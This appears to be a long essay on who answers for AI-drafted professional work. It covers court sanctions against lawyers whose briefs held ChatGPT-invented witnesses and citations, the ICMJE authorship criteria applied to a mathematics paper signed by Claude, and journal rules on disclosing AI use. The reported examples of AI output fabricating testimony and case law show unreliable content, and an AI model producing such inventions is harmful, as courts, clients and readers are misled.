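# Who Signs Off When an AI Drafts Professional Judgments

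## What a professional signature is for

When a named person signs off on a piece of work, they approve it for release and accept responsibility for it. Lawyers sign court filings, engineers seal drawings, physicians sign clinical notes, and researchers put their names on papers. The signer has often written little of the work. Clerks, trainees and assistants have long supplied drafts, and generative AI systems now supply many of them too.

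A murder appeal in New Mexico is one example. Stephen Aarons, a private attorney in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who had received a life sentence for killing the mother of his children. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes how Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he signed and filed contained testimony from people who did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the New Mexico Supreme Court's order, reports four invented witnesses, two of them police officers, along with false testimony attributed to three other people and misrepresentations of two of the court's own earlier decisions.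 Aarons admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law before signing. Although ChatGPT had produced the false testimony, the court sanctioned Aarons because he had signed the brief. It held him in contempt, fined him $5,000, struck every brief in the appeal and referred him to the state's disciplinary board.

### Four jobs in one mark

A signature on professional work does several jobs at once, and they are easy to run together because one stroke of the pen does them all:

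- It identifies a person, so that anyone with a question knows whom to ask.
- It warrants that someone competent checked the work.
- It controls release. Until someone signs, the brief or the drawing is a draft, and nobody should rely on it.
- It exposes the signer to consequences if the work turns out to be bad.

Legal scholarship on signatures grew up around contracts, wills and bills, but its categories are close to these. *The Signature in Law*, a history of the subject, treats *The Signature in Law*

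A signature serves chiefly as evidence that the signatory approves and adopts the contents of a document. It also has a cautionary function, because signing prompts the signer to take care, and a protective one, because the recipient can assume the signer gave the contents full attention. Its channelling function is to mark the point at which the act becomes legally significant.

People have long disputed how far a signature can guarantee the signer's attention. In 1952 an English solicitor, Charles Goodman, sent a company called J Eban Ltd a bill for around £50 and signed the covering letter with a rubber stamp. Estates Gazette's *Do electronic signatures work?* recounts the company's objection that a statute required a solicitor's signature and that a stamp was not one. Two of the three appeal judges sided with Goodman because he had used the stamp intending to authenticate the letter as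 his own. Lord Justice Denning dissented, arguing that handwriting carries "a guarantee that the person who signs has given his personal attention" (quoted in Lamont, 2019, *No more waiting for the ink to dry*), whereas anyone in the office can apply a stamp.

Denning's view lost, and English law has since moved further from it. In *What is a Signature?*, Reed (2000) traces a shift from judging a signature by its form to judging it by its function, which is mainly to give evidence of who signed, that they meant to sign, and that they adopt the contents. Courts applying that test have accepted a name typed under an email and a click on an "I accept" box. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a judge accepted a footer that Microsoft Outlook had added automatically. Lamont remarks that such a footer is open to the same criticism Denning made of the stamp.

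Reed's list does not include reading the document. A person can adopt a text without reading it, which may be tolerable for a contract, since the careless signer is usually the one who suffers. When a professional signs carelessly, a client, a patient or the people under a bridge suffer instead. So the professions need more than a signature to assure others that the signer checked the work. They rely on rules about what a signer must have done beforehand, and sometimes on an attestation, a signed statement that the signer performed or reviewed specified work. Aarons's signature did three of its four jobs. The court knew whom to summon, the brief went into the record, and the court had someone to penalize. But Aarons had not checked the brief, and the court could not tell that from the signature.

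### Answering for work, paying for it and doing it

Exposure to penalties is only part of what people mean when they call a signer accountable. The most useful definition comes from a work of public administration, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. It describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his forums include courts and professional disciplinary tribunals, so the definition readily applies to professionals who sign.

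Bovens says "may" because the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because it covers informal ones, such as a ruined reputation, and ones that the forum itself does not impose. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, had filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. The court thought serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but issued only a public reprimand, given the professional consequences he had already suffered.

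Bovens also argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not put anyone in front of a forum. By that reasoning, a line saying "drafted with AI assistance" would not make anyone answerable for the draft. *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality we admire in people and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call someone to account. A careful signer whom nobody can question has only the virtue, so conscientiousness is not enough either.

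Being answerable, then, means having to explain and justify the work to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty for harm. It can fall on people who had no control over the work, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence, and an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining what went wrong. People can also be answerable without being liable, since a disciplinary board can demand an explanation for careless work that harmed nobody. Doing the work is separate from both, as with a ghostwriter, who writes the text but isn't called before any forum to explain it.

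### When a signer is answerable in more than name

Bovens's definition settles whether a relation counts as accountability at all. It leaves open whether the person in the dock could have done any better. An organisation could satisfy the definition by paying someone to sign everything unread and take the blame, and most people would think that a sham. For a signer to be answerable in more than name, four conditions seem necessary:

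1. Others can identify the signer.
2. The signer had the time, skill and information to catch the error.
3. The signer can explain the work when someone asks.
4. The consequence the signer faces matches what the signer controlled.

When work passes through an organisation, it can be hard to identify who is responsible for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people touch a decision that an outsider cannot work out who contributed what. One remedy he describes is hierarchical, with the person at the top answering for everyone below. A single signature on a team's work operates in the same way. It solves the identification problem, but Bovens notes the moral objection that the punishment may bear little proportion to what the individual did. He thinks individual accountability, which judges people on their actual contribution, is morally far more adequate, and he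 cites medical tribunals as an example. Sign-off does not fit fully into either model, because one person answers for all of the work, yet the professions like to judge that person on his or her own conduct. The fourth condition is an attempt to keep both of these features.

The second condition has no counterpart in Bovens's definition, and AI drafting makes it the hardest to meet. Engineering's version is responsible charge, the rule that licensees may seal only work they had direct control over and professional knowledge of. Time matters as much as knowledge. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware brief that cited authorities an AI system had made up. The magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received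 the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

That outcome fits the fourth condition, but if receiving things late softens the penalty, a signer has some reason to do so. The best reply is probably that the signer still chooses whether to sign without time to read, and the Delaware judge did find a violation.

Explaining the work requires records as well as memory. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes an order against a lawyer named Millan, who filed a draft he had bought from a contract lawyer through a service called LAWCLERK. By Millan's account, his staff later learned from LAWCLERK that he should have reviewed the draft himself and that, under company policy, none of the drafter's documents survived. Although he could tell the judge where the brief came from, he could not explain how its contents were produced.

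Aarons met all four conditions, so he was fully answerable. The court could find him, he had the case materials and the training to check them, he explained himself at a hearing, and the omission was entirely his own. The mechanism worked, but only after the false brief was filed, and his client had to start the appeal again with a public defender.

### Clerks, residents and machines

Senior professionals already sign work that juniors draft. Judges sign opinions their clerks drafted, attending physicians countersign residents' notes, and senior engineers seal calculations run by someone two years out of university. Professions have tolerated this practice, and trained their members through it, on the understanding that the senior person reviews the draft and answers for it. An AI drafter takes the junior's role, but it differs from a junior in at least three ways that affect the signer.

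No one can discipline an AI drafter. The judge in Millan's case fined him $1,500 and told him to report himself to two state bars and to report the contract lawyer who wrote the draft to the New York bar. A human drafter could lose her licence or at least her job, so she has her own reasons to be careful before the work reaches the signer. A developer can retrain a model, and a firm can stop using it, but neither step brings anyone before a tribunal. According to 404 Media's *18 lawyers caught using AI explain why they did it*, lawyers caught with AI errors most often blame their assistants. A disciplinary board can at least question a human assistant as well as the signer, but when the assistant is software, the board has only the signer to question.

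A saved chat session may preserve every instruction and every version of a draft, which is a more complete record than LAWCLERK could offer. But it preserves only the exchange, and if the signer asks the system to justify a sentence, the answer is more text that the signer has to check.

An AI's errors also read fluently. A tired associate leaves signs of her mistakes, such as a missing date or a paragraph that turns vague where the research ran out, and a supervisor who has worked with her for a year knows where to look. The false material in Aarons's brief apparently included statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt, the kind of dull, specific detail that real testimony contains.

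The best-known error of this type is the hallucinated citation, a reference or quotation that an AI system invented or attached to a source that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) quotes the chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court on a trial court's order in a murder case. He counted at least five citations to cases that do not exist, and at least five more to cases that do not support the point, including three quotations that do not exist. A reviewer can catch an invented case in seconds by searching a legal database. Catching a real case cited for something it never held requires reading the case, and a reviewer who has just confirmed that the case exists may feel that the checking is done. Reviewers also tend to relax when a machine is usually right (automation complacency)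 and to give its output more weight than the evidence supports (automation bias).

An AI system can also produce more drafts than a signer has time to check. Suppose a brief runs to 12,000 words and cites 40 authorities. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes 50 minutes, and checking the authorities at five minutes each takes another three hours and twenty minutes, so a proper check takes a little over four hours. That was a small addition when an associate needed two weeks to write the brief. An AI system can draft it in minutes, and an office that generated ten a day would need more than forty hours of checking for each day's output. Juniors used to write slowly enough that review could roughly keep up without anyone planning for it. With an AI drafter, somebody has to decide how much work one person may sign in a day, or signers will end up reading less of what they sign.

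## Who can be the author of AI-drafted research

In research publishing, the byline (the list of names under a paper's title) serves as a signature. It also gives credit, which a lawyer's signature on a brief mostly does not. Hiring committees and funders count papers, so being listed benefits even someone who would rather not answer for the contents. Much of the guidance on authorship deals with people who want the credit without the responsibility, and editors wrote most of it before chatbots could draft papers.

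### Four criteria for authorship

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations journals in many other fields have borrowed. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
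2. Drafting: writing the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approval: final approval of the version to be published.
4. Accountability: agreement to answer for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An AI system can meet the contribution criterion for authorship. A model that analyses a trial's data has done the same work that earned many human co-authors their place. How much counts as "substantial" is vague, and ICMJE concedes that published lists of who did what don't settle the question. The authors, rather than journal editors, decide whose contribution qualifies, and their institution investigates if they cannot agree.

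A person can meet the drafting criterion by reviewing the text critically, even if they wrote none of it. A researcher who designed and ran a study and had a model write it up can therefore be the paper's author, provided they read the draft properly. But an author must also have contributed to the research. If a model had the idea, did the analysis and wrote the paper, the paper has no author under these rules, because the human who checked it didn't contribute to the research and the model can't be held accountable for it.

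It is harder to say whether a model can approve a manuscript. Approval matters because the person giving it could have refused and kept the paper from being submitted. A model can output a sentence approving a manuscript, but it can't block submission if its operator decides what to submit.

Authors who are accountable for a paper agree to see that questions about it get answered, and they should know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts. They do not guarantee that every line is right. An AI agent with an email account could reply to an editor's query, perhaps very well, but it would have no obligation to reply, and no university could discipline it for ignoring the query.

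ICMJE excludes AI from authorship, however much the model contributed, because authors must be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work and chatbots cannot be. infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023) reports similar reasoning from the leaders of arXiv, the archive where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. They added that a program cannot agree to the archive's terms and conditions. Making models more capable therefore does not weaken the exclusion. ICMJE does warn researchers not to use the criteria to exclude colleagues, and anyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to help draft and approve the paper, but nobody can give a model an equivalent chance to become accountable.

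### Guests and ghosts

Medical editors had already seen credit separated from responsibility through guest and ghost authorship. A guest author is named in the byline without having done the work, and is typically a department head or an eminent professor whose name lends the paper weight. A ghost author did the work but is not named. The two often occur together. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues, writing in the medical journal JAMA, used documents from lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx to show how this worked at its maker, Merck. Company employees or paid writers prepared manuscripts, and academics then joined as named authors, often in the leading positions. The practice was not confined to Merck. A survey by Joseph Wislar and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2011, found that about a fifth of articles in six leading medical journals had a guest author, a ghost author or both.

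The ICMJE criteria address both guest and ghost authorship. Raising the money or generally supervising the group does not make someone an author, which rules out many guest authors. Writing assistance doesn't either, but the paper should acknowledge the writer, so readers at least know that person was involved.

An AI-drafted paper can have both a guest author and a ghost author. If a model did the analysis and the writing, and a professor skimmed the result and put her name on it, she is the guest and the model is the ghost. Readers need to know whether any human understood the work well enough to catch a mistake, and the byline conceals this. In the Vioxx case, bylines concealed the hidden writer's interest in the result.

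### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the background. In a finite-dimensional space, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem was whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace.

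Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that, according to the paper's closing note, an internal research model obtained the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The byline names none of them. ICMJE's rules don't bind a mathematics paper on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so Anthropic broke no rule, but the ICMJE rules are still a useful test of who is responsible for the paper.

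| Criterion | Claude | Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Yes, it found the proof | Doubtful on the published account |
| Drafting | Yes | Yes, they reviewed the argument and worked on the text |
| Approval | No, it had no power to withhold the paper | Yes, if they were among those who decided to release it |
| Accountability | No | They could accept it, but the byline commits none of them by name |

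The researchers' contribution is the most debatable entry. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, lists what a human may do when an AI system produces a theorem: choose the problem, design the prompts, guide the exploration and select the final argument. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would likewise give credit for choosing the problem, and also for taking responsibility for the mathematics. Someone at Anthropic who did these things for the invariant subspace problem could fairly claim to have helped conceive the work. But the closing note credits the researchers only with work done after the proof existed. They read and confirmed the proof, as a journal's referee does, and referees are not made authors for that. Building the model is also a weak claim to authorship, because it is closer to building a telescope than to making the observation.

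So on the public record, nobody meets all four of ICMJE's authorship criteria. Naming the company in the byline does not change this, because ICMJE allows a group to sign a paper only if the individuals who take responsibility for it are identifiable.

How much this matters depends on what can go wrong. A computer has checked the proof line by line, so its validity does not depend on anyone's reputation. That check does not settle whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, compared the two and found that they match. For readers who want a named person to explain the proof, it also points to a written walkthrough of the construction by the mathematician Cătălin Badea, who had no part in producing the proof.

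A proof checker also can't determine whether a paper properly credits earlier work. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction taken from an October OpenAI result on a related but easier question. The paper acknowledges this. If a mathematician thought the acknowledgement was inadequate, only Anthropic's staff could check the record, decide whether to amend the text, and make the change.

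Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, who worked on the same problem, did answer for their work, and they fully met the accountability criterion for authors even though their proof was wrong. In January 2013 they announced a proof of the opposite result. Within days other mathematicians found a gap. When the pair could not close it, they withdrew the paper and promised to make no further announcement until other specialists had reviewed the work. They published a more modest version in 2016.

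Anthropic came closer to this with an earlier paper by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, which raised a long-standing lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians studied and validated the paper, then wrote a concise note on the proof for experts. People who can restate a proof in their own way can probably also defend it.

Some mathematicians would list the model as an author. Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, summarises an argument by Max Lieblich of the University of Washington that AI contributions should be treated like human ones, with co-authorship for substantive work and an acknowledgement for assistance. If a byline records who did what, he has a point, because a paper that leaves out Claude after it did substantive work has a ghost author. But readers also use the byline to find out whom to question.

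Venues could separate these functions. Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science, lists each work as "contributed by" a named person and labels how much of the text humans wrote and which parts a human understands. Readers can then tell whether a paper is mostly machine-written but fully understood, or the reverse. The labels depend on the contributor's honesty, since Hexagon does no peer review and does not vouch for correctness.

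### What journals, archives and conferences require

Because AI cannot be listed as an author, the rules apply to the people who used it. ICMJE (2026) updated its recommendations in January 2026, adding Section V on AI and revising its guidance on scientific misconduct. Journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and authors should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. Within the paper, they should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and any use for data collection, analysis or figure generation in the methods. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE also asks users to name the tool and its purpose.

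ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states that authors should carefully review and edit what the AI produced, be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may amount to misconduct. The duty to review is weaker than the rest because authors get little guidance beyond the word "carefully." They also don't have to record what they checked or how, so an editor who suspects that nobody read a draft usually has to infer it from the mistakes.

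Other bodies agree that AI cannot be an author but have set different rules for its use. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took its position in 2023 and added that a tool with no legal personality cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, but later that year allowed it with detailed disclosure. *Nature* chose disclosure from the start. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model.

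| Body | What authors must report | Exemption or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Whether and how they used AI, in cover letter and paper | Nondisclosure can count as misconduct |
| COPE, 2023 | Which tool they used and how, in the methods or a similar section | Leaves penalties to journals |
| *Nature*, 2023 | Use of language models, in the methods | Exempts AI-assisted copy editing |
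| *Science*, late 2023 | Tool, version and full prompts | Editors may decline the paper |
| Elsevier | Use in preparing the manuscript, in a separate declaration | Exempts basic grammar and spelling checks |
| ICLR, 2026 meeting | Any use of a language model | Organisers may reject without review |
| arXiv | Significant use | One-year ban for unchecked AI output |

These differences are awkward in practice, as the rules on language help show. A researcher who has a model polish her English does not have to disclose it at *Nature*. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* also regards spelling and grammar help as generally acceptable, but says editors should still ask about it and authors should still disclose it. An author who sends the same manuscript to several journals in turn may have to rewrite the declaration each time.

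arXiv is stricter about responsibility than the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Each person who signs an arXiv paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however the authors generated them. A statistician who contributed one table is therefore responsible for a hallucinated citation in a colleague's introduction. ICMJE lets co-authors answer for different parts, as long as they know who did which.

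Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model produced. His examples, reported by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. The rule does not penalize authors who use AI heavily but check everything. However, an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and verifies that the references exist can avoid the ban without reading the argument.

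Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical ceiling on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI tools have put it in doubt. The archive received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap to keep moderation fair. It also happens to cap how many papers one person can sign off, which few professions have attempted, though two a month is still a lot to check if a model wrote them both.

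A few venues have listed AI systems as authors. In 2023 the journal *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial with ChatGPT as a co-author, then issued a correction removing ChatGPT from the byline. Agents4Science, an online conference that the Stanford computer scientist James Zou and colleagues held in October 2025, required papers to have an AI system as first author. The organisers presented it as an experiment in what such research would look like. By contrast, GenRxiv, an archive created specifically for AI-generated research, accepts only humans as authors and identifies them through ORCID, a registry of researchers. Authors have to confirm only that they have reviewed the work and checked its accuracy, and they don't have to disclose AI use.

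### Review in place of disclosure: the EU's exemption

GenRxiv does not require disclosure when a human takes responsibility, and European law has a similar exception. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act's timetable set Article 50 to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 offered extra time within Article 50 only for providers' separate duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form.

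Lawmakers evidently thought that readers need a warning about AI text mainly when no one takes responsibility for it. ICMJE asks for both review and disclosure. The Act is also looser because its "legal person" can be a company. A publisher could take editorial responsibility for a text without any individual doing so, which would not satisfy ICMJE.

It is unclear how much research the provision covers. The results of a vaccine trial surely inform the public on a matter of public interest, but a paper on operator theory might not. If the Act did cover the Claude paper, Anthropic would probably have little trouble complying, since its researchers reviewed the text, the company could hold editorial responsibility, and the byline discloses the AI's involvement anyway. A publication can therefore comply with European law even if nobody qualifies as its author under the ICMJE criteria.

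The exemption is less reassuring because the Act does not define the "process" of human review. That process could be a week examining the data or ten minutes reading the abstract, and a reader who sees no AI label cannot tell whether a human wrote the text or only approved it.

### Whether authors disclose

Mathematicians have argued about disclosing AI use more openly than most. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 grew out of a workshop of around 60 researchers and policymakers, and that disclosure was among its main recommendations. Three months later, Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, looked at what his colleagues were doing in practice.

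For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 new arXiv submissions in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September, which had around 300 authors. He found no AI statement in 85 of them (55.9%). In six, the authors stated that they had used no AI; in eight, they declared using it only for things like language or figures; and in 53 (34.9%), they declared using it for the mathematics. The two fields hardly differed. De Bie then wrote to the authors individually, asking them to add a statement or commenting on the one they had. He had received 33 replies by the time he published. Several authors promised to add a statement, some refused to name the model they had used, and some replies were AI-generated.

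The count covers one week in two fields that De Bie chose because he follows them, so it is weak evidence about mathematics as a whole. He counted statements about AI use and could not measure the use itself. If every statement was truthful, the true share of papers with AI in the mathematics could be anywhere from 34.9%, if none of the authors who left out a statement used it, to 90.8%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the lower figure is probably an underestimate, which seems right, but he cannot tell from his data by how much. A missing statement does not prove that anyone broke a rule, because arXiv asks authors to report significant use but does not ask others to declare that they had none.

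Larger studies use software to estimate how much text came from a language model, compare that with what authors declared, and find a wide gap. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined more than 5,000 journals, about 70% of which had adopted an AI policy. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Among the roughly 75,000 papers in their full-text sample published since 2023, they found 76 that disclosed AI use. Even if only one in ten of those papers had received AI help, only about 1% of the papers that needed a disclosure would have had one.

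The American Association for Cancer Research ran a similar check on its own journals, which already required authors to disclose AI use at submission. Its detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and fewer than a quarter of the authors who had used AI disclosed it. This is stronger evidence of rule-breaking because the authors were asked directly.

Detectors recognise wording, so they cannot distinguish a researcher who had a model tidy her own paragraph from one who had it write the argument, and journals such as *Nature* exempt the tidying. They also miss AI help that leaves no trace in the prose, such as a proof that a mathematician got from a chatbot and then wrote out himself. This may partly explain why declared use looks so much higher in De Bie's count than in He and Bu's. Authors in De Bie's count were reporting mathematical help, which people seem more likely to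 think worth mentioning, and they were writing later, when more colleagues were doing the same.

An unenforced disclosure requirement doesn't seem to achieve much. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference whose call for papers required AI disclosure. The rule was vague, violators were rarely disciplined, and only a few of the well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be useful. Of the 42 papers in his pile, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss six of those at a glance. The others took more work, and one had good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs were empty. In another case, the authors admitted in their reply to the referees that they had never read their own submission. A language model had written all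 of it, and they intended to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing system. SODA hid authors' names from reviewers, so Kretschmer couldn't tell who any of these people were.

### What disclosure costs, and what it buys

Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which participants trusted people who disclosed using AI less than people who did not. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. The experiments covered settings such as grading and advertising, so the results may not fully apply to referees reading a technical paper. Still, a junior researcher deciding what to put in her acknowledgements might reasonably assume that they do.

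The finding about exposure is an argument for honesty only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose an author loses an amount *d* of trust by disclosing AI use and a larger amount *e* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*. An author who thinks only of reputation does better by staying silent whenever *p* × *e* is less than *d*. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, silence is better as long as the chance of exposure is below one half, and nothing in the detection studies suggests that the risk is close to that high. ICMJE appears to recognize the problem, since it warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked.

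According to Torres, Lieblich thinks the word "disclose" builds shame into the norm for reporting AI use, because we also use it for conflicts of interest and criminal records. The experiments are consistent with that worry, but they don't show that a friendlier word would help.

Although disclosing AI use can make readers trust authors less, a detailed statement helps referees see where to look, which a fluent AI draft does not. De Bie recommends that authors say which models they used, for which section, theorem or lemma, and whether for exploring, proving or reviewing. A referee who reads that a model proved Lemma 4 can then concentrate on checking that proof. A vague statement such as "We used AI tools in preparing this manuscript" reduces trust just as much but gives the referee no such guidance. If authors are going to lose trust by disclosing, journals should at least make sure that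 the disclosure leads to some checking.

People still disagree about whether authors should name the AI tool they used. ICMJE and De Bie want it identified. Guo wants authors to report what the tool did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and normally to leave the brand out of the published statement so that papers don't become advertisements. What the tool did is surely more useful to a referee, though the model and version could matter later if a particular system turned out to make a characteristic error. A confidential note to the editor would cover that case.

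De Bie also asks authors who used no AI to say so. He reports that the publisher Springer told the editorial board he serves on that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. If Schilke and Reimann are right that compulsory disclosure reduces trust as much as voluntary disclosure does, authors who disclosed AI use would still lose some trust under such a rule. But authors who wanted to hide AI use would have to put their names to a false statement instead of just leaving the information out, and an editor can treat a false statement as misconduct without first arguing about whether the use was significant enough to report.

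## What lawyers and judges certify when they sign

Court rules define what a lawyer's signature on an American court filing means, whereas the meaning of a researcher's byline depends on journals and readers. The rules' definition applies whether or not the lawyer had it in mind when signing. In federal trial courts, its main source is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which reached roughly its present form in 1993 and does not mention AI.

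### Rule 11, step by step

1. At least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission.
2. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies four things: that it has no improper purpose, such as delay; that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it; that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation; and that its denials of fact have a similar basis. The lawyer certifies these things to the best of his or her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".
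3. An opponent who thinks the certification was false serves a motion for sanctions and then waits 21 days before filing it, which gives the lawyer time to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also act alone, by ordering the lawyer to show cause, meaning to explain why no sanction should follow.
4. Any sanction must go no further than deterring a repeat requires. It can be a training order, a fine paid to the court or, in some cases, the opponent's legal fees.

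A brief that relies on an invented case breaches the second certification, because a fake opinion is not existing law.

Whether an inquiry is "reasonable" depends partly on the circumstances. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule listed some of them, including how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer who had passed the case along. But the test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed that every citation was real can still violate the rule. *Hill v. Workday* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in an employment case, collects the main authorities. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document. An appeals court had already held in 1986 that a signer cannot simply hand the inquiry to co-counsel. Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty,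 meaning that someone or something else can help with the checking, but the signer remains responsible for whether it was done.

Rule 11 exempts discovery motions, which concern what information each side must hand over. The drafters expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct there, but those rules don't cover false statements of law, a gap the *Hill* order also describes. The brief in *Hill* concerned discovery, so the judge had to rely on local rules and the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. Appeals courts have separate signature and discipline rules.

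### When the firm answers as well

Until 1993, the signer answered alone under Rule 11. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a trial judge had imposed a $100,000 sanction on a law firm after one of its partners signed papers containing a baseless forgery claim. The Supreme Court held that the rule allowed a sanction only against the individual who signed. Justice Scalia reasoned that the rule was meant to make signers recognize their personal responsibility, and that a lawyer who could share it with the firm would feel it less. Justice Marshall, the only dissenter, thought that a firm facing sanctions would have more reason to supervise its lawyers.

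The 1993 amendment adopted Marshall's position by making a firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees, "absent exceptional circumstances". The drafters thought this fair because the amendment also introduced the 21-day period in which a firm can withdraw a bad paper.

The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, has copied that language into its own Rule 11. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026) applied the rule to a brief containing fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The signer, Richard Rollo of the firm Richards, Layton & Finger, had filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Vice Chancellor Will ordered him and the firm to show cause. Rollo had to say who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief and what instructions the paralegal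 received. The firm had to produce its AI policies and identify any exceptional circumstances.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a trial of the tool he used, and had left citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In November the court fined him $2,500 and decided not to penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). So a court can fine the signer alone even when a rule makes the firm jointly responsible. Still, the show-cause order required the firm to explain itself, which nobody could have demanded under *Pavelic*.

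### Whether a familiar tool needs less checking

Lawyers also answer to the ethics rules of the states that license them. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some version, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts cite it often. It covers several duties, four of which bear on sign-off:

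- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do. They don't have to become experts in AI.
- **Verification.** They must check the output to a degree that suits the tool and the task.
- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on AI and see that lawyers and other staff get training.
- **Candour.** Before filing, lawyers must review AI-generated analysis and citations, and they must correct any false statement already made to the court.

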